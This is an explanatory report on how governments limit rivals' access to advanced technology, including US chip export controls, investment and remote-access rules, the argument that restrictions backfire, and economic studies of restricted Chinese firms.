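# Controlling advanced technology by means other than export restrictions as foreign industries mature

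## What other ways are there to control a technology besides restricting its sale?

Governments that want to keep an advanced technology from a rival have mostly restricted what their own companies may sell abroad. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send specified goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign buyer, or forbids sending them at all. In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of machines for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth, and several prominent Americans tried to get round the bans with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The leading modern example is the American effort since 2022 to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

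Technology also crosses borders in ways other than sales. Investors bring management experience along with their money, engineers change employers, programmers rent distant computers over a network, and companies from rival countries write technical standards together. A government can try to act on any of these. In this report, a non-export instrument is any measure that limits a rival's access to technology, or its gains from it, without restricting hardware sales. Such measures become more relevant as the rival's industry matures, because a sales ban has little effect on a country that can make the product itself.

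### How export controls work

The United States adopted its first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949. That year, it and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to align their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and members of its looser replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot block one another's sales. American controls now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

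Most of the relevant rules concern dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a Commerce Control List with a technical description of each controlled item and the reason for controlling it. A company that needs a licence applies to the bureau, which has nine days to decide the case, ask for more information or refer the application to other departments. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may each review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. Disputes go through three levels of committee and can end with the president. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service.

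One ground for appealing a denial is foreign availability. The bureau may reverse its decision if buyers can readily get the item from a non-American source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. This provision reflects a general weakness of export controls, which keep an item from buyers only as long as nobody else will supply it.

Before the chip rules, a small share of American exports to China required a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* estimates that about $22.6 billion of the $124.6 billion in American exports to China in 2020 involved technologies on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for exports worth $478 million.

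Unlike the Commerce Control List, which covers items, the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations controlled items, and the requirement can extend to ordinary goods that appear on no control list. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, a committee of officials from several departments adds an organisation when it reasonably believes the organisation is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so in future. A listed organisation can ask in writing to be removed. According to the bureau's guidance, the licence requirement applies whether the organisation is the buyer, the end user or a forwarding agent in someone else's deal, and reviewers most often start from a presumption of denial.

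Officials can still approve exports under a presumption of denial. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security reportedly licensed over $100 billion of exports to two listed companies, the telecoms group Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The report also describes how companies avoid restrictions that apply only to named organisations. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a government consortium. The bureau did not list Honor, which resumed its partnerships with American and other foreign suppliers. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies in which listed organisations own at least half, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it through 10 January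 2027.

### The American chip controls of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the bureau went beyond naming companies and restricted a field of technology for the whole of China. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered both the buying and the making of advanced chips. Exporters now needed a licence to sell China certain high-performance computing chips. They also needed one to supply any factory in China that made chips past set thresholds:

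- logic chips, which do the computing, with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers denote newer generations);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would judge those of multinationals case by case.

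Chip designers soon built products that fell just under the limits. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI, could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100 to China, so it offered the A800 and H800, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted those too, by measuring a chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia followed with the H20. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes the third large package, issued in December 2024. It controlled 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and it added 140 entries to the Entity List. The bureau also widened the foreign direct product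 rule, under which the US government claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

In 2025 the second Trump administration required licences for the H20, then granted them in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a conditional regime in which sellers must disclose end users, submit chips to outside testing and show that American customers will not face shortages. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. It has since stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

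The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that it would choose a few technologies critical to national security and guard them strictly. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, set out the policy in speeches in the autumn of 2022. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo argues that the yard was never small, because officials counted chips, chipmaking equipment, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as security concerns, and these together cover whole supply chains. He adds that nobody in the industry considered 16- or 14-nanometre chips advanced in 2022, when leading producers were already at 7 and 5.

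Triolo works for an advisory firm as well as for the Asia Society, and he describes the costs in more detail than any benefits. But the bureau's own statement of purpose supports his point about breadth. In 2024 the bureau said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor ecosystem. Setting the threshold behind the frontier makes sense for the second aim, since a factory that has mastered an older process is better placed to attempt the next. But holding back an entire industry requires restricting a wide range of technology. Defenders of tighter controls accept much of the economic cost because they think advanced computing could shape future military balances.

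### How technology reaches a rival

Even under this wide set of rules, the Congressional Research Service reports, China still had access in 2025 to resources such as computing rented from third parties, research and development, open-source technology, older manufacturing processes and training for Chinese staff. It also notes that American joint ventures and research centres in China had supported some of the country's advances in chips.

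Governments can also restrict outbound investment, which can transfer expertise that controls on goods don't cover. In *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, testimony to a congressional commission, Emily Kilcrease (2024) distinguished passive capital from "smart money", which brings expertise with it. China has plenty of capital, so simply withholding American money would achieve little. But a chip factory also needs people who can run a complicated supply chain, keep skilled workers and find a commercial strategy that survives world competition. A young company may need an investor's coaching, contacts and reputation. None of this is the kind of technical information an export licence describes, and Kilcrease, a former trade official, thinks export controls could never capture it. She proposed investment rules to complement them.

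The table matches each channel to the instrument that acts on it. The last column gives each instrument's main effect, though some have more than one.

| Channel | What the rival gains | Instrument | What it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Chips, machines, components | Export control | Inputs |
| Investment in the rival's companies | Capital, management know-how, contacts | Outbound investment screening: a government forbids its own investors' deals or must hear of them | Inputs |
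| Takeovers by the rival's companies | Ownership of a firm, its patents and its staff | Inbound investment screening: a government reviews foreign purchases and stakes | Inputs |
| People | Skill and experience that documents do not hold | Limits on work, study, hiring and shared research | Inputs |
| Remote services | Use of computing or AI models without owning them | Limits on remote access | Inputs |
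| Shared standards | Technical knowledge, and products that work with everyone else's | Rules on taking part in standards bodies; choice of standard | Inputs and customers |
| Sales revenue | Money and experience for the next generation of products | Import bans, tariffs, purchasing rules | Customers |

### Denying inputs and denying customers

Denying inputs means withholding something the rival lacks and needs in order to build or use a technology. Denying customers, which can hurt only companies that have something to sell, means keeping the rival's finished products out of a market so that its companies earn less and have less to spend on improvement.

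The United States has tried to cut off both Huawei's inputs and its customers. To restrict inputs, the first Trump administration put the company on the Entity List and in 2020 extended American controls to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for it. Over the same period, Washington campaigned to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G phone networks around the world, because American export law did not directly control whether a third country bought a Chinese base station.

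The two aims can also conflict. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China denies an input to Chinese AI developers, but it also leaves Chinese chipmakers with customers they might otherwise have lost. This is one source of the backfire argument, the claim that restricting exports speeds up the target's own industry enough to defeat the purpose. Martijn Rasser took a middle position in *To Protect America’s Edge, Focus on Tech Indigenization* (2020), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wanted to control chipmaking equipment and the expertise to use it but keep selling China most ordinary chips, which would earn American companies revenue and give China less reason to make its own. The paper predates the October 2022 rules by two years, but the trade-off it describes remains.

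### Where the boundary blurs

US export law covers more than sales abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, called a deemed export. An American laboratory that would need a licence to send a design process to China therefore also needs one to show that process to a Chinese engineer in the United States. The bureau reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4% of its total, and about 44% of them concerned Chinese nationals.

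The chip rules of October 2022 restricted US persons (citizens, permanent residents and companies of the United States, and anyone in the country) from supporting advanced chip production at certain Chinese factories without a licence, even if they exported no equipment. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export law to remote access, the use of computing hardware over a network without owning it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau did this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies.

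A lawyer would call all three of these export controls, but sorting instruments by what they withhold is more useful for judging what they can achieve than sorting them by statute. On that basis, limits on people and on rented computing belong with the non-export instruments. Any such classification has some overlap. The remote access rule, for example, is a condition on the use of chips, so its reach depends partly on whether data centre operators still want the chips that Washington controls.

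### Three stages of maturity

How effective a policy instrument is presumably depends on how mature the foreign industry is. A dependent industry relies on imports. A substituting industry makes weaker versions of foreign products, and its government often promotes import substitution, the replacement of foreign products with domestic ones. A self-supplying industry meets its country's needs and also exports.

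The three labels are an organising device, not a finding about how industries develop. An industry may skip a stage or slide back to an earlier one. A country can also be at different stages in different technologies. Huawei sells network equipment abroad, as a self-supplying industry does, but some experts regard HBM as a chokepoint for its AI chips, meaning an input that few suppliers can make and that buyers cannot soon replace.

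Denying inputs to a foreign industry probably hurts it most while it depends on imports, and less as substitutes improve. Denying it customers should have almost no effect while it is dependent, and more once it relies on exports. The effect of restricting know-how is harder to predict. An industry that is replacing imports may already have bought its machines but still lack people who can run them well. If so, limits on investment or skilled workers could matter more at that stage than before. These are guesses that need to be checked against the record for each instrument.

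## Why might export restrictions speed up a competitor's own industry?

Export restrictions may speed up a competitor's own industry by pushing customers toward its domestic producers. Castro (2026) makes this argument about AI chips in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Five years earlier, Chinese AI companies had relied overwhelmingly on American hardware and written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Once they could no longer count on supplies, they moved orders to domestic chipmakers. Huawei gained the most, and it spent more on research, expanded production and improved its chips.

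A domestic supplier gains practice as well as revenue, because customers find faults that the maker's own tests miss. Customers also adapt to the supplier, so a company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips, or tuned a production line around a Chinese machine, must pay to switch back. Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute partly supported by corporations, notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. American companies lose sales that would have helped pay for research. Castro concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept weaker chips, but he doubts that the delays will matter if they end in a stronger competitor.

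The fear of being cut off can be enough to make a country develop its own suppliers. In April 2018 the first Trump administration restricted sales of American-designed chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The following year Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant American export control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 report by Gregory Allen for CSIS, a Washington think tank. China's central government also told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip sector. The threat of losing access to better foreign machines makes it easier to defend subsidies for mediocre domestic ones.

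The evidence that American companies lost sales is weaker, at least for chipmaking tools. CSIS found from company accounts that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. The most likely reason is that Chinese factories bought tools early because they expected bans, so the losses may only have been postponed. The companies also supplied more of these orders from abroad, because the earlier rules covered only goods leaving the United States. As a result, the United States lost some manufacturing even where its companies kept their customers. The companies' sales to China rose from 1.1 times the value of American tool exports to the country in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024.

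### A toolmaker with and without foreign competition

A hypothetical example shows why a ban can make such a difference to a domestic producer. Suppose a country's chip factories buy 100 etching machines a year, and each model stays on the market for five years. Foreign companies sell a good machine for $6 million. A domestic company could develop a weaker one for $500 million and build each copy for $4 million.

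| Invented figures | Foreign machines on sale | Buyers fear a ban | Ban in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines sold per year | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Price of each | $5 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Earnings over five years, before development cost | $50 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| Profit or loss after development cost | −$450 million | −$300 million | +$300 million |

While foreign machines are on sale, no sensible investor would fund the domestic one without a $450 million government subsidy. If factories fear a ban, they place some orders at home as insurance, which cuts the necessary subsidy to $300 million. Under the ban, the project covers its costs without a subsidy, even though factories buy 20 fewer machines because the domestic model can't do everything they need. The foreign suppliers lose 90 sales a year, worth $540 million. If they spend 15% of revenue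 on research, their research budgets shrink by $81 million a year.

The result depends heavily on the cost of developing the machine. If the restricting government also cuts off foreign components and engineers, and this raises the cost to $900 million, the domestic company loses $100 million even with the market to itself. It may also fail to produce a working machine however much it spends, in which case the extra demand doesn't help it.

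### When delay is worth the price

The restricting country can still gain overall if the ban delays its rival for long enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country stays two years behind the technological frontier while it buys foreign tools. A ban puts it seven years behind, and its own toolmakers then close the gap by half a year every year. It returns to its old position after ten years and reaches the frontier after fourteen, which it would never have done if it had kept buying foreign tools.

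If the extra lag in each year is added up, the restricting country gains 25 "lag-years" in the first decade. It then loses up to two a year, and its total gain falls to zero midway through the twenty-fifth year. If the rival's toolmakers learn twice as fast, this happens after about twelve years.

These calculations treat a lead today and a lead in twenty years as equally valuable, which few people in the debate believe. A government that expects advanced computing to shift the military balance within a decade would accept the later loss for the early gain, while one that expects a long commercial rivalry would hesitate. A lag of the same length also leaves a larger gap in performance when progress is faster. If performance doubles every two years, a country seven years behind has chips about 11 times worse than the best, and if it doubles every year, 128 times worse. But the best chips may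 improve more slowly if leading companies lose the revenue that funds their research.

The calculation also assumes that without a ban the rival would have kept buying foreign tools forever. If the rival would have built its own industry anyway, the ban causes less of the later loss.

### China's plans came first

China's government set out to replace foreign chip technology long before 2018. A national science plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 the government created a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which took a stake in the toolmaker AMEC the next year. A 2015 roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nanometre production by 2020 and 30% of that for 20–14 nanometres by 2025. By 2030 they were to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest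 patterns on chips.

CSIS uses this record as its main reply to the backfire argument, and adds that China has advanced furthest in industries without export controls. China dominates solar cells and the equipment for making them, though the United States never restricted that equipment. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and worked closely with local suppliers, who now also serve its Chinese competitors. Selling freely to a country, or manufacturing there, can therefore train rivals too. Within the chip industry, Bernstein Research expected in a 2024 review that China would beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that technical difficulty predicts Chinese progress better than the severity of the controls.

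This shows that American controls did not create China's ambition, but it is less persuasive about companies. A factory manager who can buy the best American machine has little reason to risk output on an unproven Chinese one, whatever the national plan requires, and YMTC changed course only after seeing what happened to ZTE. Allen accepts that the controls made both the government and companies keener on domestic equipment, but he objects that wanting better equipment isn't enough to produce it.

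The research spending of eight large Chinese toolmakers fits this view reasonably well. It grew very fast from 2015, both before and after the controls began, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 increased demand for Chinese tools while leaving their makers free to buy American parts and advice, and that the rules of 2022 and 2023 then took much of that help away. Another explanation he gives for the slowdown is that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines and so needed fewer domestic ones. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries.

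### More research, less technology

*Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate whether extra research makes up for lost access to foreign goods. In the model, a larger market encourages companies to do research, and traded goods carry knowledge across borders. Using patent citations from 1996 to 2019, the paper estimates that 10% more trade brings roughly 3% to 5% more knowledge. It then raises the cost of exporting American dual-use goods to China in the model.

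Chinese companies in the affected sectors did more research, as the backfire argument predicts, but not enough to make up for learning less from imports. Their technology fell below the level it would otherwise have reached. American companies, with a smaller market, did less research. Real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

The model reproduces a pattern that other economists have found in Chinese data from the years around China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Sectors that faced more import competition increased their research spending more slowly but advanced faster. However, the result for export controls comes from a simulation and depends on how much companies learn from the goods they import. Trade figures don't measure what a Chinese toolmaker learns by taking apart a smuggled machine or hiring a foreign engineer. Statistical studies of the firms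 that the United States restricted test the effect more directly.

### Why partial damage may cost more than it gains

Even a control that weakens a foreign industry can leave the restricting country poorer. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) defines "sabotage" as any measure that lowers foreign productivity and calculates its effect on American real income, leaving security aside.

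In a standard model of two countries, Home and Foreign, buyers get each good from whichever country makes it more cheaply. If Home slightly damages Foreign's production of a good that Home imports, Foreign is still the cheaper producer, so Home keeps importing the good and pays more for it. If the damage is severe enough, production moves to Home. Home's consumers pay more for the good in this case too, but demand for Home's workers rises, and their wages rise relative to foreign wages. An hour of their work then buys more of everything Home still imports, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade.

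For complete sabotage of a small group of goods, the net gain per unit of spending affected is approximately

1 / [(1 + θ)(1 − m)] − ln(h / f).

Here θ is the trade elasticity (how strongly trade responds to costs), m is the share of Home's spending that goes to imports, and h and f are the costs of making the good in Home and, before the sabotage, in Foreign. The first term is the gain from better terms of trade, and the second is the cost of making the good in the less efficient country. If two equal countries each import half of what they use and θ is 4, the first term is 0.4, so Home gains from sabotage as long as its cost of making the good is less than about 1.49 times Foreign's. Home gains most where the two countries are already close competitors.

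For semiconductors, Liu and colleagues use a fuller model in which Americans buy both domestic and foreign chips. In their data, the United States imports 57% of its chips. They calculate that partial sabotage lowers American real income, while comprehensive sabotage raises it. The results are worse when θ is 4 instead of 2, and even large-scale sabotage then adds less to American income than a small transfer of technology to foreign chipmakers would.

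These results assume that sabotage costs nothing to carry out, that the foreign country neither retaliates nor changes its policy, and that producers don't improve with practice. Liu and colleagues regard learning by doing as a further reason to sabotage a rival, but a Chinese toolmaker sheltered from foreign competition also learns by doing. The foreign country in the model also represents the whole world outside the United States, so comprehensive sabotage would move production of all American chip imports to the United States, including those from friendly countries. By the figure they cite, China has only 22% of the world market, so damage to China alone might fall in the range where the United States loses, and some of the production could move to Taiwan or South Korea instead.

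The model assumes that controls lower foreign productivity, so it can't show whether they backfire. It does give a reason to distrust weak controls. CSIS gives a strategic reason, arguing that weak controls still push American companies to manufacture abroad and Chinese companies to invest at home, but deny China relatively little.

Lam and Santacreu (2025), in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, find no case for export controls if a government cares only about consumption. Controls can be worthwhile if the government also values its technological lead for security reasons. But if tighter controls make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy stops short of a full ban.

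### American satellites after 1999

Communications satellites are a well-known precedent for the argument that export restrictions can backfire. In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports, to the looser rules for dual-use goods. By then, two Chinese rockets had failed while carrying American-built satellites. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China's launch company find the causes, and officials feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles. A 1998 law put satellites back under ITAR starting in March 1999.

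The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives the American share of the world market on three measures.

| American share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

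Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the fairest comparison because American companies built most of the large low-orbit fleets of the late 1990s, which inflated the earlier figures in the second row. Europe's share of all commercial communications satellites rose from 9% to 23%. Companies reported in the survey that they had lost $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, mainly because licensing was slow, though the government denied fewer than 1% of applications.

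China's response best fits the argument that export restrictions backfire. After 1999 its satellite operators bought nothing subject to American export rules and ordered from European and Israeli companies instead, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. China also developed its own large satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Young (2009), who co-chaired an expert group on the American space industry, told Congress that the controls had motivated India's space programme as well. He thought foreign capabilities would have spread without the controls, but more slowly.

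The case that export restrictions did lasting damage to American companies is weaker. The head of an American trade association called the market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). But *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the American share of manufacturing revenue had begun to recover by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, a year before Washington relaxed the rules. Hoffner blames much of the earlier fall on the collapse of the telecoms boom, which bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar. Manufacturers also record revenue in the year a satellite is launched, often three years or more after it was ordered, so many of the satellites counted in the 1999–2001 figures must have been ordered before the law changed.

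Hoffner is also sceptical about the "ITAR-free" satellites that the French company Alcatel began to advertise in 2002. The first did not fly until 2005, and by 2013 Alcatel's successor had dropped the line. American investigators found that the best-selling model had contained controlled American parts. Hoffner's figures for the industry's recovery include revenue from government satellites, so the rebound may partly reflect American public spending and does not prove that foreign customers came back.

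### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government also treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, largely to preserve its ability to read foreign communications. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possibilities. The version of Netscape's web browser sold in American shops used 128-bit keys.

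In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee concluded that U.S. export controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. One survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and an earlier count had found about 450 foreign ones. But few foreign companies built encryption into the everyday programs that businesses wanted, and some of the stand-alone products were poor. One British program accepted a single character as a key, though the committee did not think American stand-alone products were any better on average. The controls also could not affect major powers, which used their own encryption.

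Nobody had good figures on market share. The committee could not establish the size of the affected market, with plausible estimates running from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) found that development was spreading to more countries. A paper from the SANS Institute, a computer security training organisation, cites an industry-sponsored count of 805 competing products from 35 countries. These findings show that foreign programmers were active, but not how much they sold or whether the controls had prompted them. The United States simplified its encryption rules in January 2000, before foreign companies had enjoyed many years of protection.

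The National Research Council worried most that a foreign supplier that sold networked software first might keep its customers after the controls ended, because businesses rarely replace such software once they have installed it. The committee expected competitors to emerge more readily in software than in manufacturing because they needed less capital. Chipmaking equipment is far more expensive to develop, which gives a ban more time to work, but the high cost also means that a new toolmaker's survival can depend on a protected home market.

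## What do studies of restricted firms show?

The best evidence that export controls make Chinese companies innovate more comes from a US rule issued in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese companies that lost access to American goods under the rule raised their research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. Studies of companies on the Entity List, most of them listed since 2018, give this view much less support, finding fewer patents, flat research spending or a steep fall in revenue.

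### The 2007 China rule

The rule required American exporters of dual-use goods to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a buyer in China would put the goods to military use. Many exporters, especially smaller ones, could not work out a customer's ties to the Chinese military, so they avoided the sales.

The way officials drew up the list gave economists something close to an experiment. A July 2006 draft covered goods under 77 customs codes. After companies commented, officials reviewed each item's military uses, the size of American exports and whether buyers could get it elsewhere, then dropped 18 codes and kept 59. Economists could therefore compare Chinese companies that had been importing the restricted goods with those that had been importing the goods dropped from the draft.

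The study compares the two groups using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in the group covered by a policy and subtracts the change in a similar group that was not covered, assuming that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy. For example, if patents per company rose from 10 to 16 in the covered group and from 10 to 13 in the other, the estimated effect would be 3 patents per company.

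Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so they replaced only part of the lost supply from other countries. Their patents in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and their other patents by 41.6%, which suggests that they redesigned products and processes as well as trying to copy the lost goods. Private companies accounted for most of the response, which was still visible six years later. Even so, the affected companies' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

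Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their patents related to those goods rose by 361%, while their other patents did not change significantly. The percentage is so large because the increase of 0.07 patents per company a year was from a base of only about 0.02. The tax records that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that had developed a good substitute by then was more likely to appear as a supplier than one that had tried and failed, so the estimate may be too high.

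The evidence that research spending rose is weaker than the evidence that patents did. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected company with one of similar size, growth and research history, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

### Companies on the Entity List

World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite for companies on the US Entity List. Their paper, *Technological Decoupling?*, used the patent records of about 28,000 Chinese companies, 182 of them matched to the list. It compared companies listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After listing, a company's patents fell by 9.9%. Weighted by citations from later patents, they fell by 14.0%.

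After listing, patent filings fell only among companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. On one measure, filings by other companies rose. Listed companies' patents had fewer American co-inventors and somewhat fewer European ones, but more from Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies. The new partners apparently did not make up for the old ones. Among unlisted companies, too, patenting was more closely associated with American collaboration than with collaboration from anywhere else.

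Listing also did less damage where Chinese technology was already strong. Companies with the largest stocks of patents lost fewer of them, as did companies in sectors where China held a large share of the inventions that Chinese and American companies had patented in all of the United States, Europe and Japan. This supports the idea that denying inputs works less well on a mature industry, but the evidence comes from comparing different sectors over the same few years, not from following one industry as it matures.

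Research spending may show the effect of a listing sooner than patents do, since a company can change its budget within a year. In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) studied companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant change in research spending after a listing. They think some earlier studies found a positive effect because they measured research intensity, which is research spending divided by total assets. This ratio rises when a company's assets fall, even if its research spending stays the same. A company that has assets of 100 million yuan and spends 5 million on research has an intensity of 5%. If its assets fall to 94 million, its intensity rises to 5.3% without any extra research spending. Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6% in the year of listing, although this result did not hold under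 a second method.

One of the earlier studies, by Hu and colleagues (2024), found that listing raised research intensity but had little or no effect on the number of patents. It also found higher total research spending, but it did not correct for how the United States chooses which companies to list. Hayakawa and Yang show that the United States is more likely to list productive companies that already receive large subsidies, and these might have spent more on research anyway.

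Government support may explain why spending did not fall. Subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23%, and the increase went mainly to companies that faced a presumption of denial. Companies whose suppliers could still get licences case by case built up inventories instead. These estimates cover only the first year after listing, which is too short a period to judge a long research project.

The average also obscures large differences between companies. Huawei raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, although the restrictions badly hurt its sales. Huawei isn't publicly traded, so it isn't in a sample drawn from the stock exchanges.

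The newest study of the Entity List, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), finds far more damage. It uses data from 2012 to 2024 on 149 restricted companies, some of them privately owned. All three researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36% lower and employment 33% lower. Solvency did not change significantly, so the restrictions seem to have made companies smaller without bankrupting them.

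That last result is partly due to the sample. The Entity List had 1,227 Chinese entries, but the study included only companies that had reported their finances for at least three years after listing, so it left out any that collapsed within a year or two. The data also don't show whether a company moved business to a new, unlisted affiliate. A deal like Huawei's sale of Honor would appear as lost revenue even though the phones still reached customers.

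Declines of this size would badly distort any study that relies on research intensity. If a company's assets fall by 36% and it keeps its research budget unchanged, its research intensity rises by 56%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Restriction | Research spending | Patents | Size of company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Specific goods, from 2007 | +49.1%, not significant after matching | +41.3% | Sales −3.4% |
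| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2019 | Not studied | −9.9% | Not studied |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2018–2022 | No significant change | Not studied | Assets −6% in first year, not robust |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, data to 2024 | Not studied | Not studied | Revenue −58% |

The 2007 rule restricted only particular goods, so a Chinese manufacturer that could no longer buy an American component could still buy other American parts, take advice from American engineers and file patents with American co-inventors. It therefore kept many sources of knowledge that would help it replace the component. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for almost everything of American origin, and its partners have reason to avoid working with it. If listing reduces patents only where it ends a collaboration, as the World Bank study suggests, then losing collaborators harmed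 invention more than losing goods did.

A ban on goods also creates a larger market for substitutes than an Entity Listing does, because it affects every Chinese buyer of the product. When the United States lists a single company, the maker of a substitute gains that company as a customer for certain, plus any others that fear being listed next.

The 2007 rule also covered different technology, a broad mix of industrial goods that included many types of machinery and electrical equipment. Since 2018 the United States has concentrated on semiconductors, AI and other fields in which a replacement may take many years to develop. Extra research spending in these fields is less likely to produce a working substitute, at least within the few years the studies cover.

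A ban puts less pressure on companies to innovate when they can buy the product from other countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data to study the American controls of 2020 to 2023 that covered all of China. American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other producing countries rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, and those from the European Union more than doubled. A Chinese factory that can buy a Dutch or Japanese machine has less need for a Chinese one. Some of these purchases were probably stockpiling, since the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, and the data only run to August 2024.

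Some of the disagreement comes from how economists count patents. The 2007 study includes utility models, a type of Chinese patent that examiners check less strictly, while the World Bank study leaves them out. China also encourages innovation with subsidies and tax breaks, which can make it worthwhile to patent an invention of little value. Earlier research that Hayakawa and Yang cite found that Chinese telecoms and computer companies were especially inclined to file patents for strategic reasons between 2007 and 2011, right after the 2007 rule. The restricted goods included more electrical machinery than the goods that officials dropped, so a patenting boom in electronics could make the rule appear to have stimulated more innovation than it did.

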